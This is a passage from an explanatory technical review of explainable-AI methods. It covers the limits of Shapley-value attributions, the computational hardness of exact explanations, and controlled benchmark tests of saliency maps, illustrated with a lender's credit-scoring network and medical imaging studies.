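The −30 for debts is correct, but an applicant would almost certainly misread it. A debt share of 45 percent lowered the score by 30 points compared with the reference applicant's 60 percent. But the score is the same for any debt share between 0 and 50 percent, and if the reference applicant had debts of 30 percent, the attribution would be 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into contributions from each feature, and treats explanation as much broader, including counterfactuals, examples and rules.

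### Two features that are always equal

The choice of stand-in values matters even more when features are related. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes a model with two features that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1 with equal chance. The model outputs the first feature, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two features' Shapley values must add up to the difference, 0.5.

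Engineers can fill in an unknown feature in two ways. Drawing it from its overall distribution breaks its link with the known feature and gives *marginal* Shapley values. Drawing it only from cases that match the known feature keeps the link and gives *conditional* Shapley values.

| What is known | v with the link broken | v with the link kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
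| Only x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. Someone who keeps the link between the two features can infer from x₂ = 1 that x₁ is also 1. The features can be added in two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes, one for each order.

With the link broken:

φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5

φ₂ = ½ [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

With the link kept:

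φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

φ₂ = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

Both pairs are correct. The marginal values describe how the output changes when someone sets the inputs by hand, while the conditional values describe how much an observer can learn about the output from each feature. Janzing and colleagues argue that only the marginal version is a proper attribution, because the conditional one gives credit to a feature that the model ignores. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) accepts both, calling marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also supports both, and notes that conditional values can reveal hidden dependencies but are much harder to estimate.

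The case for marginal values is stronger when someone wants to know why a network gave a score. Suppose the model output x₂ instead of x₁. The conditional values would still be 0.25 and 0.25, while the marginal ones would swap. The two models agree on every real input, so nobody would notice the difference until drift broke the link between the features. Only the marginal values could have shown the difference earlier. But to calculate them, engineers must run the model on inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur, and a network's output there may mean very little. Conditional values are better for some purposes. For example, a lender worried that postcodes stand in for ethnicity could add ethnicity to the list of features, even though the network never receives it, and see how much of the score is attributed to it.

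The label "SHAP" doesn't specify the version used. According to Janzing and colleagues, the theory behind SHAP used conditional values, but the software approximated them with marginal ones. Technical documentation that reports SHAP values without naming the value function is therefore ambiguous when features are correlated.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no importance ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which means roughly that equally good models exist that rely on the features differently. In the example of the equal features, training could just as easily produce the model that outputs x₂ as the one that outputs x₁. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it can change when engineers retrain. A ranking that stays the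 same is wrong about one of the models. Engineers could leave the two features unranked, but that makes the ranking incomplete. If a lender retrains its model every quarter, the main reason in its refusal letters could switch between two correlated features even though its applicants and error rates hadn't changed.

### One attribution, opposite behaviour

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can fail completely for methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that have two properties that sound desirable. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference cases. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature,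 each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

The three possible debt terms below show how the failure arises in the lender's network. The postcode term is unchanged, and the reference applicant is still at D = 60.

| Debt term | Value at D = 60 | Value at D = 45 | Attribution to debts | Total score if the applicant cuts debts to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × max(0, D − 50) | 30 | 0 | −30 | Stays at 10 |
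| 2 × (D − 45) | 30 | 0 | −30 | Falls to 0 |
| −2 × (D − 45) + 6 × max(0, D − 50) | 30 | 0 | −30 | Rises to 20 |

All three networks give this applicant a score of 10, and any complete and linear method attributes −30 to the debts in each. Paying off debt would leave the score unchanged under the first network, raise it enough to get the loan under the second, and lower it under the third.

The theorem makes this general. A user has two hypotheses about how the output changes as one feature varies near the applicant, and must choose between them from the attribution alone. *Sensitivity* is the worst-case chance of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true, and *specificity* the worst-case chance of keeping the first when it is true. For any complete and linear method,

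specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin works as well as using the attribution, because the attribution depends on how the model behaves at the reference cases, which may be far from the applicant. One can keep the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change it elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case being explained and that some reference cases lie outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes the bent functions, which are made of a few straight pieces. Moderately sized networks built from units like the lender's can represent these functions. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply and the attributions are informative.

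Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in simple curves and in trained networks, which matters because nobody trains the bent functions in the proof. For curves of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the true slope in 25 to 50 percent of cases. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all of their experiments. The plain gradient, which is the slope at the applicant's own input, is reliable for small enough changes, so more elaborate methods are not always better.

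This misreading occurs in serious research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion may well be correct, but the Shapley values don't establish it.

### Relevance and sufficiency

Another criticism comes from logic and uses the notion of a *sufficient reason*, a set of features whose current values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. For the refused applicant, the postcode figure of 9 is a sufficient reason on its own, because debts can only add points. The debt share of 45 percent is not, since the same person in a better postcode would get the loan. The explanation in the letter therefore fails this test, although the debt share was a sufficient reason under the lender's written policy.

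In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a sufficient reason minimal if, after dropping any feature from it, the remaining features no longer guarantee the prediction. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that Shapley values can conflict with this classification.

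One of their examples fits a lending rule. The lender manually reviews applicants who are self-employed and have missed a tax payment, and applicants who are not self-employed and have missed a rent payment. Under this rule, a self-employed applicant who has missed a rent payment but no tax payments is not reviewed. The only minimal sufficient reason for that outcome is that the applicant is self-employed and has missed no tax payments, so the missed rent is irrelevant. If all combinations of answers are equally likely, the missed rent still gets a Shapley value of 1/8, because the Shapley formula includes orders in which the missed rent is revealed before self-employment, when it makes a review more likely.

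The opposite error, giving a relevant feature a Shapley value of 0, also occurs. For a self-employed applicant who has missed both kinds of payment, self-employment has a Shapley value of 0 even though it belongs to a minimal sufficient reason. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a starker example. Its model outputs 1 when the first feature is 1, and either 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second feature, when the first is 0. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone determines the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and the second feature's is 0.25.

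To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9 percent an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input. These percentages overstate how often the problems occur, because each function has 16 inputs and one bad input is enough to count it. Irrelevant features ranked first in 1,664 of about 1.05 million function-and-input pairs, or 0.16 percent. Most of these functions also look nothing like a trained model, and the count treats all inputs as equally likely. A follow-up paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), extends the argument to functions with any number of features, and another, *Refutation of Shapley Values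 for XAI* (2023), reports similar problems in some publicly available classifiers.

A defender of Shapley values can accept all these calculations and still object to the word "misleading", because the values divide up a departure from the average, and a feature can contribute to that without being part of any guarantee. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* defends the definition of relevance by citing its long use in logic, which makes it respectable but doesn't show that it is what every user wants. The critics have a stronger case against how others promoted the method. Huang and Marques-Silva quote the promise in an influential 2010 paper that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a contribution of 0, and most readers would take the applicant's rent to be such a feature.

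The critics have since narrowed their claim. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva traced the fault to the value function and kept the Shapley formula. If a set of features is worth 1 when it guarantees the outcome and 0 otherwise, then under the lending rule self-employment and the clean tax record get 1/2 each and the rent gets 0. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proves that its scores are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. But calculating such scores requires knowing which sets of features guarantee the outcome, and for a neural network that takes a great deal of computation.

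### How hard exact explanations are to compute

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that algorithms can solve that fast. NP is the class for which they can check a proposed solution that fast. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one *NP-complete* problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

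*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classifies several explanation tasks by complexity for networks with yes-or-no inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends the results on smallest sufficient reasons to continuous inputs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) adds a result on contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that could alter the output if changed. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives the complexity class of computing exact Shapley values.

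| Task for a neural network | Complexity | What the hardness result assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest features to change to alter the decision | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Check that a given set of features is sufficient | coNP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Find the smallest sufficient set when the other features take fixed reference values | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Find the smallest sufficient set whatever values the others take | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P ≠ NP, and NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ for the claim that it is harder than the NP-complete tasks |
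| Find a contrastive reason with no superfluous feature, judged against a data sample | No polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP |
| Compute exact Shapley values | #P-hard | P ≠ NP |

(Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that are thought to stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. #P is the class of problems that count solutions instead of finding one.)

None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. P versus NP is still open, so the results in the table have not been overturned, but "not in polynomial time" still allows for an algorithm much faster than trying every combination. The theorem on attribution and opposite behaviour and the counterexamples about relevance need no hardness assumption.

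Approximation doesn't help much in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues proved that, for a network with n features, finding a sufficient set guaranteed to be within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard for any ε above zero, whether the other features take reference values or random ones. Since no set can have more than n features, this rules out nearly every useful guarantee. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that computing conditional Shapley values is intractable for several kinds of neural network and for collections of decision trees, and that the same is true of the marginal and single-reference versions, which ignore the dependence between features.

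Simpler models are easier to explain in this sense, though decision trees are surprisingly hard. According to Barceló and colleagues, finding a smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time for a linear model but is NP-complete for a decision tree. People can read a small tree at a glance, so computational difficulty is not the same as difficulty for humans, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove that, for one restricted type of network, networks with 36 layers are harder to explain than networks with 6. This result is probably the least secure of the group because it relies on a more specialized assumption, that a sequence of complexity classes called the W(Maj) hierarchy never collapses.

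*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) is about the length of explanations rather than the time it takes to find them. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, to prove that if an AI system performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both interpretable to people and completely faithful. Such a system must have complex behaviour, and a short description can't reproduce all of it. The paper recommends giving up complete faithfulness. The proof covers only explanations that match the system in every case, so an interpretable explanation that is right 99 percent of the time may still be possible.

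### Narrower questions and easier networks

The best response to most of these results is to ask less of an explanation. The refused applicant wants to know whether paying off debts would help, and the lender can find out by rerunning the network with the debt share at 40, 30, 20 and so on. The score stays at 10 every time. The lender doesn't need an attribution for this, and the answer doesn't depend on a reference applicant.

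Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs such a test needs. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to know whether it changes by at least ε anywhere within a range of width δ. A test with n random runs never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92 percent. The cost rises exponentially when the user varies several features together, and for ten features it is about 20,000 runs. That is still cheap for a credit model that scores thousands of people a second, but it would be hopeless for all 200 features of the lender's larger network at once. So the user has to decide in advance which question matters. (The user also needs a value for L, which can be difficult to establish for a deep network.)

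Another response is to look for kinds of network where exact answers are feasible. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) studies binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Exact Shapley values become tractable for these networks if their width and number of connections are limited, but limiting the number of layers alone is not enough. *Verified SHAP* instead computes provable bounds on the exact values, so a user can know how far off an estimate might be.

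Engineers can also train a network to be easier to explain. Bassan and colleagues gave their networks a second output that marks a set of input features as sufficient for the prediction. During training they ran the network again with the unmarked features altered, and minimized

prediction error + λ × (change in the prediction) + ξ × (size of the marked set)

On handwritten digits, the marked sets averaged 1.4 percent of the pixels and remained sufficient in 99 percent of tests, and the network's accuracy rose slightly. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the sets averaged under 0.5 percent of the image but remained sufficient in only 81 percent of tests, and the network's accuracy fell by 4.7 points. Anchors, a standard post hoc method, produced sets for ImageNet that remained sufficient in 89 percent of tests. These sets covered a fifth of the image, and each took about two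 minutes to compute.

This is promising for narrow tasks, but "sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than in the logical definition. For the image tests, Bassan and colleagues searched for small changes that would alter the prediction, and a failed search does not prove that none exist. The method also works only for networks trained in this way, so a lender could not use it to explain the model it already runs and would have to replace that model.

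### From a class of models to one deployed model

Most of these theorems are about whole classes of functions, and a deployed model is a single function, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not show that any particular SHAP value misled a loan officer. The lender's large network may be nearly linear around most applicants, in which case its attributions would predict the effect of small changes quite well. But nobody can tell from the attributions alone whether it is. An auditor who finds SHAP values in a lender's technical documentation could reasonably ask which value function and reference cases the engineers used, and ask for direct tests of any claim about what would change a decision.

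Hardness results are similarly limited, because they concern the worst case. Bassan and colleagues note that theirs do not directly limit the running time of methods that produce good guesses. For a particular network and applicant, a solver might find a small sufficient reason in seconds. If it also proves that those features are sufficient, the proof is valid for that network whether or not P equals NP. So far, researchers have mostly managed this with small networks, decision trees and linear models. The proof also covers only one set of weights, so a lender that retrains its network needs a new one.

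A proof about a network's function cannot establish what will happen to the applicant. Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs as causes of the output inside the computer and make no claim about causes outside it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that attributions describe real-world causes only under assumptions that people rarely state and that seldom hold. This applicant would certainly have scored 6 with a postcode figure of 7. But if the applicant moves to such a postcode and borrows more to pay a higher rent, the debt share could pass 50 percent and the lender would refuse the loan again.

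## What controlled tests show about explanation methods

Proofs about whole classes of models don't establish how well explanation methods work on the networks people train. To test this, researchers need cases where they already know why a model gave its answer. They create such cases by scrambling a network, planting a shortcut in its training data or building a model by hand. Most of these tests use images because people can inspect an explanation of an image at a glance, but the tests also show that a glance is a poor way to judge whether an explanation is correct.

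### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

A *saliency map* is an attribution for an image, drawn as a picture whose brightest pixels supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind uses the size of the gradient, |∂S/∂x|, which measures how steeply the score S for the predicted class responds to a small change in each pixel x. These maps tend to look grainy, but several variants produce cleaner ones. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backprop produces crisp maps by discarding negative values as the calculation works back through the layers.

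Grad-CAM is coarser. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter k produces a grid of numbers Aₖ showing where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last such layer and gives each one a weight αₖ, which is the average slope of the class score over the cells of that grid. The map is

max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose a network that recognizes ducks has a filter that responds to beaks, with a weight of 2, and a filter that responds to grass, with a weight of −1. If the beak filter outputs 3 in a cell and the grass filter outputs 1, the cell's total is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. A cell with only grass has a negative total, so it stays dark. The grid is often only 7 by 7 for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backprop map to add detail.

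### Scrambling the network

A saliency map that describes what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a widely used image network, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output layer, and drew new maps at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized over 95 percent of those labels.

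The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using a trained network.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird in one photograph remained visible in the method's maps through several stages of scrambling the network, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself. An analyst judging by eye could easily have accepted the map of a scrambled network. But the signs of the attributions lost all relation to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that all the methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified were sensitive to scrambling.

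Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, then criticized the test itself. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a method may highlight it for both a trained network and a random one, and that similarity would not be evidence against the method. They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Guided Backprop passed this version of the test because it highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the relevant one for the trained network.

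Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic flaw, which is that maps score well on the test if they change, and pure noise changes every time. They proved that maps with no correlation between them get close to the best possible score on the usual similarity measure, although such maps contain no information. They also showed that scrambling only the upper layers leaves much of the network's computation intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of lake, the upper layers can't respond to it even after scrambling, so a faithful map should keep that patch dark. When they instead blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's output fell, Guided Backprop did better than the gradient and integrated gradients.

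The objection about lower layers is much weaker when every layer is random, so the 2018 result still counts against Guided Backprop on the images tested. But passing the test is weak evidence for a method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity of its maps after scrambling as a sign that they highlight what the model sees, although noise would have produced equally low similarity.

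### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A harder test is closer to what an auditor would want from an explanation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, with a hospital's tag pasted onto every training image of a child before puberty. To confirm that the networks had learned to rely on the tag, the researchers added it to images that a network had placed in other age groups and counted how often the network changed its answer to "pre-puberty". They kept networks that switched more than 85 percent of the time and compared them with clean networks that switched less than 10 percent of the time. They repeated this with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and with two other cues, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

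The table compares each method's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A map identical to the ideal would score 1, and an unrelated one would score close to 0.

| Method | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores the tag | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
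| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map highlighted it slightly more for the network that didn't use it. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

An investigator who doesn't suspect the tag might only look at images without one. For three of the methods, the two kinds of network gave different maps for untagged hands, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak on the paper's scale. This difference is little help in practice, because the investigator has no clean network for comparison and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

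The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. People who had received no warning about shortcuts gave a defective network a median rating of 3 out of 5 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 if they saw none. Among those who had received a warning, only users of TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names, clearly rejected the defective network. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but someone has to think of the concept "hospital tag" before TCAV can test for it.

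*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion. It proposes scoring any type of explanation by how well it separates networks with a planted cue from networks without one, and argues that some explanations may detect cues the user doesn't know about. This is a fair objection to the word "ineffective", but the practical difficulty remains, because telling that two networks differ is easier than identifying what is wrong with a single network.

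The equivalent test for text uses a meaningless word that reveals the label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a protocol by Bastings and co-authors, who inserted such words, verified that the model used them and checked whether attribution methods ranked them near the top. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the results depended on the task, the cue and the dataset.

### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

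One way to check whether a network that reads scans relies on signs of disease is to compare its heat map with what a radiologist marks. A team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta made this comparison for seven widely used saliency methods on chest X-rays. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, the maps did worse than human clinicians and may not be ready for clinical use.

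Other studies report much better agreement. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM maps of 912 lung scans with radiologists' outlines of tumours. The average intersection over union, which is the area marked by both divided by the area marked by either, was 0.72. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps of chest X-rays and judged that 95 percent at least partly matched the expected abnormality, though 9 percent showed attention to visible artifacts. All 100 came from images that the network had classified correctly, so the result is probably better than it would be across all images. Finding one kind of tumour is also a narrower task than locating many conditions on an X-ray.

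None of these comparisons measures faithfulness, because the radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, not what the network used. If a network relies on a hospital tag, a faithful map will highlight the tag and score badly. A map that covers the lung only because lungs are usually in the middle of the picture will score well. Poor agreement can therefore come from a bad map or a bad network, and the comparison can't show which.

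### When methods disagree

Engineers who want reassurance often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about the top features, their order and their signs, and paid little attention to the exact numbers.

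Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, news text and photographs. One table, with seven features, came from COMPAS, software that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on this table, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news text, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of an image (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had almost no correlation (0.001).

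This comparison had no planted answer, so we can't tell from the figures whether any method was wrong. Much of the pattern follows from how the methods are defined. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, agreed strongly, and so did integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, which both measure contributions. Slope methods disagreed with contribution methods. A slope and a contribution can differ and both be correct, as they did for the refused loan applicant's debts.

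How people chose between conflicting explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they picked SHAP in 67 percent of the cases where it was an option. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Matching intuition makes an explanation plausible, but it is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

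The paper's most quoted figure is that 86 percent of practitioners resolve disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve them. The figure comes from 14 people, of whom 7 had personal rules, 5 had no method, and 2 tried to measure faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them. A lender would then have fewer conflicting explanations to deal with, but the agreement would no longer be independent evidence that the explanations are correct, because the engineers optimized for it. A model's owner can also deliberately make the model's explanations look innocent.

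### Models that need no separate explanation

If explanations of black boxes are this unreliable, one option is to stop using black boxes where the stakes are high. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Cynthia Rudin, 2018) argued that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice, and recommended designing models that are interpretable from the start instead. With a points scorecard, for example, the calculation is itself the rationale, so there is no separate explanation to check for faithfulness.

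*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case in one of its ten lessons on data analysis. Machine learning developed on low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, where an occasional error does little harm. In high-stakes decisions even one error can be too many, and it is unclear that a black box is ever necessary. The paper adds that most people never try to build an interpretable model. At the lender in the earlier example, the network beat the old paper scorecard, but nobody had tried to build the best possible scorecard from the same data.

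The argument depends on how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up. On two tabular datasets that Krishna and colleagues used, it gives up no measurable accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy on COMPAS | Accuracy on German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Logistic regression adds up weighted features much as a scorecard does, while the other three models are hard to read. But the datasets are small. The German test set had 200 applicants, so the gap between logistic regression and the neural network is eight people. The COMPAS models predicted the software's own rating rather than whether anyone reoffended, and the rating may be easier to predict. Krishna and colleagues write that complex models often achieve higher accuracy, and a lender with millions of records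 and 200 features could well find a gap. It should measure that gap before accepting a network it can't explain.

Rudin's alternative is much weaker for images and text. A scorecard can't assign meaningful points to a single pixel, and no interpretable model drafts letters as well as a large language model. Rudin did include computer vision among her examples, and researchers have built image networks that are partly interpretable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* describes one designed to be interpretable at the level of image patches, but knowing that a patch mattered doesn't reveal what in it mattered. Building interpretability into a network can also reduce accuracy. The self-explaining networks of Bassan and co-authors, described earlier, lost 4.7 points on ImageNet. Organizations that process images and text will therefore still need post hoc methods, and need to know which ones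 work.

### The benchmarks of 2026

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 explanation methods on eight image networks, using the same 1,000 photographs. One network was convolutional and the other seven were vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and combines information across them. A method's rank on one network was a poor guide to its rank on another. The average correlation between rankings was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings.

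Grad-CAM looked excellent at first. On three transformers, its brightest point fell inside a box around the object in every photograph. But the boxes were large and central, and a random point would have fallen inside 61 percent of the time. Nishankar and colleagues then measured how much of each map's total brightness lay on the object's exact outline. No method they scored this way exceeded 0.60, and VarGrad, which records how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. (VarGrad has its own weakness. On one transformer, tiny changes to some images altered its maps drastically.)

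An outline of an object, like one drawn by a radiologist, does not establish why a network gave its output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) comes closer by removing one part at a time, such as the wings, from artificial pictures of birds and recording how much the network's output changes. That change is the part's true importance for that network, whether or not the network has learned anything sensible. The paper also converts the birds' outlines into time series, which are sequences of measurements like those from a heart monitor.

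*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied a similar idea inside a language model. It used 100 pairs of texts that differed by a known edit to test whether attribution could identify the internal features that the edit affected.

| Material | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, convolutional network | Share of the map on the object (random: 0.18) | Grad-CAM and VarGrad, 0.58 |
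| Photographs, original vision transformer | Same | Grad-CAM, 0.56 |
| Photographs, EfficientViT-B2, a more economical transformer | Same | VarGrad, 0.57 (Grad-CAM: 0.27) |
| Artificial birds | Overlap with true importance (perfect: 1) | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, 0.38 |
| Artificial birds | Telling relevant regions from random ones (chance: 0.5) | LIME, 0.93 |
| Time series | Overlap with true importance | RISE |
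| Internal features, after an insertion | Telling edited features from others (chance: 0.5) | SHAP, 0.79 |
| Internal features, after a removal | Same | SHAP, 0.52 |

(DeepLIFT traces the difference from a reference input back through the layers. RISE hides random parts of the input many times and records how the output responds.)

No method was best on every test. On the bird images, LIME was best at finding relevant regions and worst on overlap. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME first divides an image into segments, which separates the bird from the background, but then fails to credit the right parts of the bird. The methods that scored highest on overlap did no better than chance, or barely better, at telling relevant regions from random ones. Their lead on overlap is also slight, since SHAP scored 0.34 with only 25 samples per image and the scores varied greatly from one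 image to the next. For a convolutional network, Grad-CAM is still a reasonable way to find roughly where the evidence lies. For anything else, an organization would have to test candidate methods on its own kind of model.

Even the tests for faithfulness can fail. A popular one hides random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the network's output matches the attributions. With the standard settings, Nishankar and colleagues got average scores between −0.07 and 0.09 for every method on every network, and found no evidence that the methods differed. A supplier could therefore report this score honestly without showing how faithful its explanations are.

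### From planted answers to natural models

A planted answer depends on how the benchmark defines importance, and benchmarks define it differently. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's importance as the change in output when they lower the feature by one small step. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of hand-built models, defines it relative to a reference input. In the lender's two-unit network, the refused applicant's debts would have a true importance of 0 under the first definition and could have −30 under the second. A method can therefore score poorly on a benchmark because it uses a different definition of importance.

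Some definitions of the true attributions also favour the method being tested. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) presents a method based on multiplying each input by its gradient, and for its more complicated datasets it also calculates the true attributions by multiplying inputs by gradients. It takes these gradients from the formula that generated the data, while the methods explain a network trained on that data. If the network has learned something slightly different from the formula, a faithful explanation of the network scores lower.

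*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and treats the shape as the true explanation because the background doesn't predict the label. This assumption is reasonable for that dataset, but not for photographs of birds, where the water behind a duck helps identify it. The paper concludes that a true explanation for real-world data is "fundamentally ill-defined". That goes a little too far, because one can still remove the water and see how the network's output changes. But removing it leaves a hole unlike anything in the training data, so the measurement also includes the network's response to the hole.

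A method's failure on a planted cue is better evidence of how it will perform on natural models than its success is. A planted hospital tag is an easy case because it is small, always looks the same and nearly determines the network's answer. A natural network may combine dozens of faint, overlapping cues. A method that can't tell whether a network uses the tag is unlikely to do better with a natural network, and one that finds the tag may still fail there.

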